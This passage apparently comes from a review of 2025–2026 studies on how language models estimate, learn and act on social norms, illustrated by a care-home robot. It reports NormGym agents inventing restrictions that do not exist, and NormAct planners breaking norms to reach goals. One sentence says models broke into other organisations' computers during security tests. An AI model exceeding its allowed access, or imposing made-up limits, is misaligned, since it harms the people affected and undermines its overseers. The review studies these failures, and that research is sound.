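The comparison favours the models, because they estimated an average while the people gave their own ratings. If half the participants rate a behaviour 3 and the other half rate it 7, the average is 5. Every participant is then off by 2 points, while a model that answers 5 has no error, even if it has no information about the disagreement. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differ, but defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting a shared norm.

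The same group later removed the problem by having 320 people estimate the averages too. In *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), six models still clearly beat the average person. People often gave extreme answers even when they were estimating an average. But each person made different mistakes, so combining many people's estimates made them much more accurate, while combining several models barely helped because the models tended to make the same mistakes. Combining people and models gave the best estimates. A care home that wanted to check a robot's judgment would therefore do better to ask a few residents than a second language model.

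The models share some mistakes about behaviour whose meaning depends on where it happens. Participants rated reading in church 6.43 on average, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people thought of hymns and scripture, while the models treated reading as a private activity that might disturb the service. All four models also rated mumbling too harshly at the cinema, where it is the politest way to talk even though people usually disapprove of it.

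Models do much worse at estimating how norms differ between countries. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average ratings in a survey where 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios. The models' estimates differed too little between societies, with a spread only 43% to 49% as large as the survey's.

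The models were also poor at identifying which societies accept a given behaviour more. The average correlation between their estimates and the survey ranged from 0.23 to 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. They did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper, possibly because people write more about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar. Prompting the models in local languages helped a little, but none reproduced the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second.

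The survey's samples weren't nationally representative, and about 70% of the respondents in a typical society were students. Eriksson and colleagues checked whether this explained the poor results by asking GPT-5 about university students specifically and comparing its answers with the students' ratings. The average correlation was 0.30, against 0.28 for the general question, so the reliance on students explains very little of the poor results.

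Telling the robot which country Lien grew up in might therefore barely help it predict what she finds rude. Her country may also be too broad a category. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) found that people agreed less in their judgments about same-country contexts than about culturally close or distant ones. They interpret this as variation within a culture, which a single answer for each country can't capture.

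### Predicting how people react to a breach

A robot that knows a norm may still misjudge what happens when somebody breaks it. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, built a test called NormReact from 450 everyday breaches, such as wearing a friend's underwear. They asked 871 Americans how observers would feel, what observers would do and what observers should do. Each participant judged three scenarios, so about six people judged each one. The observer could be close to the offender, a more distant acquaintance or a stranger, and this made a large difference to what people expected:

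| Observer | Does nothing | Confronts the offender |
|---|---|---|
| Family member or close friend | 22% | 35% |
| Co-worker, acquaintance or distant friend | 38% | 12.5% |
| Stranger | 60% | 8% |

All six models in the study (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and three smaller open models) tended to predict sanctions where people expected observers to do nothing. Gossip was the clearest example. People treated it as a moderately common response among acquaintances, but the open models overpredicted it by up to 66%. When asked what observers should do instead of what they would do, the models moved from gossip to open confrontation, while people still preferred restraint.

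The models erred to different degrees. The larger ones and one of the open models moved towards inaction when the observer was a stranger. When predicting whether a stranger would feel anger, contempt or disgust, Llama 4 Scout identified 96% of the cases in which people expected such a feeling, but only 69% of its positive predictions were right. Claude identified 73% of the cases, and 80% of its positive predictions were right. A robot that used Llama's predictions would therefore miss less hostility than one that used Claude's, but would more often predict hostility where there was none.

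Rai and colleagues also report that the models' predictions of behaviour got worse as observers became more distant. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted sanctions that people also expected with the share of expected sanctions that the model predicted. For what observers would do, the average fell from about 0.8 for close relations to 0.48 for strangers. (Another passage gives 0.69 for close relations, so the size of the fall is uncertain.)

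Part of the fall may come from the measure. A program that always predicts a sanction scores 0.89 if people expect one in 80 cases out of 100, but 0.57 if they expect one in only 40. Strangers sanction less often, so a model equally biased towards punishment for every kind of observer would still score worst on strangers.

These comparisons are with people's expectations, not observed reactions. Rai and colleagues point out that people often overestimate how strongly others will enforce a norm. If the participants did so here, the models are even further from what would really happen. The study also covers only American norms and doesn't test whether different wording would change the answers.

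This kind of error matters most for an agent built on Hadfield and Weingast's theory, because the agent decides what to do by predicting sanctions. If it expected too many sanctions, it would hesitate to do harmless things. If its designers also had it enforce norms, it might reprimand a visitor for something the residents would have tolerated.

### Learning a norm from scratch

Unlike these two tests, *NormGym* requires a model to learn something new, because its norms are arbitrary and exist nowhere else. It is a grid world with ten layouts, including a café, a bank and a library. A newcomer joins a community of scripted agents and must do an errand, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. One hidden norm applies to everyone. An agent that breaks it gets a red X for one step and loses 20 points, twice the reward for reaching a goal.

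The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café, where at least one other agent breaks the norm, and keeps a written statement of what it thinks the norm is. It then takes its last statement into six test episodes for each of the 50 norms, three in the café with new starting positions and goals and three in a different layout. The researchers arranged each test so that taking the shortest route would break the norm. To succeed, the newcomer must reach both goals without ever breaking the norm. The table shows how often the three strongest models succeeded in the café.

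| Kind of norm | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access (12 norms) | Nobody may leave by the left door | 69.4% | 69.4% | 36.1% |
| Procedure (11) | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns | 48.5% | 45.5% | 0% |
| Coordination (16) | The queue for the counter zigzags | 66.7% | 20.8% | 37.5% |
| Allocation (11) | Where agents may sit depends on the colour of their shirt | 30.3% | 48.5% | 15.2% |
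| All 50 | | 55.3% | 44.0% | 24.0% |

In the unfamiliar layouts, the overall figures were 51.3%, 40.7% and 16.7%, so most of what the two better models learned carried over. Four small open models almost always failed. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its success rate in the café rose from 44.0% to 90.7%, so its main difficulty was finding out the norm, not following it.

The ranking of the models is less certain than 300 test episodes would suggest. Each model learned each norm only once and used the same statement in all six tests, so its score depends on 50 attempts at learning. With so few attempts, luck could explain some of the 11-point gap between Opus 5 and Sol.

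The reported score for people is far higher, at 88%, but it counts only the best attempt at each of 25 norms. Fifty participants tried two norms each, so each norm had about four attempts. If every attempt either succeeded or failed, with a 41% chance of success, the best of four would succeed 1 − 0.59⁴ = 88% of the time. The average participant could therefore have done worse than Opus 5. The 88% does show that people can solve the tasks, which is all the researchers wanted to confirm.

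The models made poor use of what they saw. Their statements improved quickly in the first 50 steps and then hardly at all, although the agents kept breaking norms. They improved most after the newcomer's own breaches, less after other agents' breaches, and barely at all after other agents complied. At one point, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that nobody may move within six squares of an agent from another group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves without a penalty. Every breach in this world draws a penalty, so any one of those moves should have been enough to disprove the rule. Sol gave it up only when it was penalised itself.

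This preference for firsthand evidence may partly reflect how the researchers presented the evidence. According to their description of the prompts, they told the newcomer in text when it had been penalised, but showed other agents' penalties only as marks in the picture. The newcomer's memory of earlier steps also included its own penalties, but only the past positions of other agents. A fairer comparison would describe everyone's penalties the same way. Even so, a care-home robot that learned mainly from its own mistakes would have to offend Ruth before it learned about her armchair, when it could have learned by watching a visitor make the same mistake.

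*NormGym* also tests for the over-imitation that Wynn and colleagues found in smaller models. The researchers took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the background agents an extra habit that nobody enforced, such as pausing after every move. Sol still succeeded every time on six of the norms and never mistook the habit itself for the norm. On one of the other two, though, it interpreted the pauses as signs of a rule about queueing and giving way. Sol did better than the smaller models, but the test covered only norms that Sol had already found easy.

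Even successful agents included rules that didn't exist in their final statements. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the rules each model stated, and it labelled 43% of Claude Opus 5's as spurious. In one case, Opus 5 correctly described a bent queue but invented a required exit route and several no-go areas. The tests penalize extra restrictions like these only if they stop the agent from reaching its goal. In a care home, they could lead the robot to avoid the lounge for no reason and never offer Lien a walk.

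Training helped only a little. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The best training method, which combined choosing permitted actions with judging other agents' actions, raised success from 0% to 13.7% (7 of 51 test episodes). The trained models still made almost no use of other agents' behaviour. Larger models might respond differently.

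Ordinary reinforcement learning also did badly. The researchers trained a separate agent for each norm for a million steps, and the better of two versions succeeded in 12.7% of the café tests and 2.0% of the tests elsewhere. The other version learned to complete every errand when there were no penalties for breaches and collisions, but achieved only 10.7% of its goals when there were. The penalties seem to have discouraged it from doing the errand more than they taught it the norm.

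These tests are still easier than real life because their norms never change and, as in the berry games, a visible mark immediately shows who has broken one.

### Acting on a norm while pursuing a goal

Even an agent with knowledge of a norm can fail to follow it while pursuing another goal. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 550 simulated scenes, each with an ordinary goal that an agent could reach with or without breaking a norm. For example, it could get across a road by using the crossing or by walking straight over. The planner, a language model that can interpret images, received a first-person view and the goal, and returned a list of actions. The instructions did not mention the norm.

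GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, acting as planners, together reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. In nearly half of all trials, they reached the goal but broke the norm. Reminding them of the general kind of norm, such as traffic rules, raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the exact rule raised it to 63.8%.

The researchers then gave Gemini 3 Pro several other kinds of help:

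| What the planner was told | Reached the goal | Kept the norm | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about norms | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| The general kind of norm | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| The exact rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |
| Relevant facts about the scene | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| Five general norms from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| A hint from a small model trained for the purpose | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |

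The norms from the database hardly changed the planner's behaviour, although nobody checked whether they were the right ones for each scene. Describing the scene without naming a norm helped almost as much as stating the norm itself. This suggests that the planner usually knew the norm but failed to notice that it applied. However, a person chose which facts to describe, and that choice gave the planner a hint. For example, someone who tells the robot that a bedroom door is closed and a resident is inside has already picked out the facts that matter.

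Zhao and colleagues found that when the rule was stated, the planner failed to recognise the relevant norm in 12.5% of trials, down from 47.3%, but sacrificed the norm to the goal, or the goal to the norm, in 21.9%, up from 6.8%. Similarly, if a care-home manager told the robot to knock, it might stop entering without knocking but leave Ruth's lunch in the kitchen.

Some of the failures are open to dispute. Without guidance, the planners never returned a shared object or washed a dish they had used. Many people would call that inconsiderate, but a planner might have stopped because it had done what it was instructed to do. Zhao and colleagues decided what counted as compliance, and acknowledge that their norms are not universal. Their scenes are also short and artificial, and the planner doesn't have to control a body.

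Agents working in real systems have also broken norms that any employee would know. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests.

### Which models have taken which tests

One model beat 98% of people at judging behaviour, and a different model kept to norms only a quarter of the time when it acted, so these results don't show that the same model can judge well and act badly.

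| Test | Larger models tested |
|---|---|
| Estimating American ratings (Strimling and colleagues) | GPT-4.5, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Estimating ratings in 90 societies (Eriksson and colleagues) | GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Predicting reactions (Rai and colleagues) | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro |
| Learning hidden norms (*NormGym*) | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
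| Acting on unstated norms (Zhao and colleagues) | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3 Pro |

No model appears in more than two rows, and none of the tests included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September 2026. Models have improved quickly on other kinds of test, so the scores for learning and acting may already be out of date. The errors that models share when they judge behaviour might last longer. GPT-5 had a larger average error than the older GPT-4.5, and GPT-5.4 underestimated differences between societies slightly more than GPT-5 did.

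The studies are also less independent than they may seem. Strimling, Eriksson and Vartanova worked on all three studies of appropriateness ratings. Bicchieri co-wrote the study of reactions, which uses her distinction between empirical and normative expectations. Hadfield co-wrote *NormGym*, which defines a norm much as her theory with Weingast does. That doesn't make the results wrong, but a researcher who thinks that some norms have no enforcement would test learning without giving anyone a red X.

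### When agents shape the norms they are tested on

Tests of one model at a time can also miss what happens when several interact. In a 2025 experiment, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli repeatedly paired language-model agents. Each agent picked a name from a short list and scored points if its partner had picked the same one. The agents remembered only their own recent rounds, yet whole groups settled on a single name. Groups could favour some names even when individual agents had no preference, and a minority of agents that kept picking another name could switch the group to it.

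These are conventions rather than norms, but the experiment is still a reason for a care home to test its ten robots together. The group might settle on a habit that no robot showed alone, such as always starting the tea round in the same corridor.

People may pick up habits from agents too. Teixeira, Shergill and Laban (2026) argue in *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks* that habits people form with language models spread to others through conversation. Rai and colleagues describe how this could change norms. When someone asks a model how others would react to a breach, the answer overstates how harsh they would be. If many people ask, they may come to believe their community is more punitive than it is and start to behave accordingly. Models' tendency to make societies look alike could have a similar effect if people in many countries relied on the same few models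 for advice about manners.

This would weaken the human standard that testers use, just as serving Lien last for a year might. Suppose the care home's staff expect people to object to 40% of small breaches, while the robot predicts 70%, an error of 30 percentage points. After a year of taking the robot's advice, the staff expect objections to 50%, so the error has shrunk to 20 points even though the robot hasn't changed.

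Neither paper shows that this has happened. Rai and colleagues measured models' predictions but not how those predictions affect the people who read them. To look for the effect, testers could record what people in the house expect before the robot arrives, then compare later changes with those in a similar home that has no robot. They would also have to ask whether anyone in the second home uses a language model, because staff and residents may consult one on their phones.
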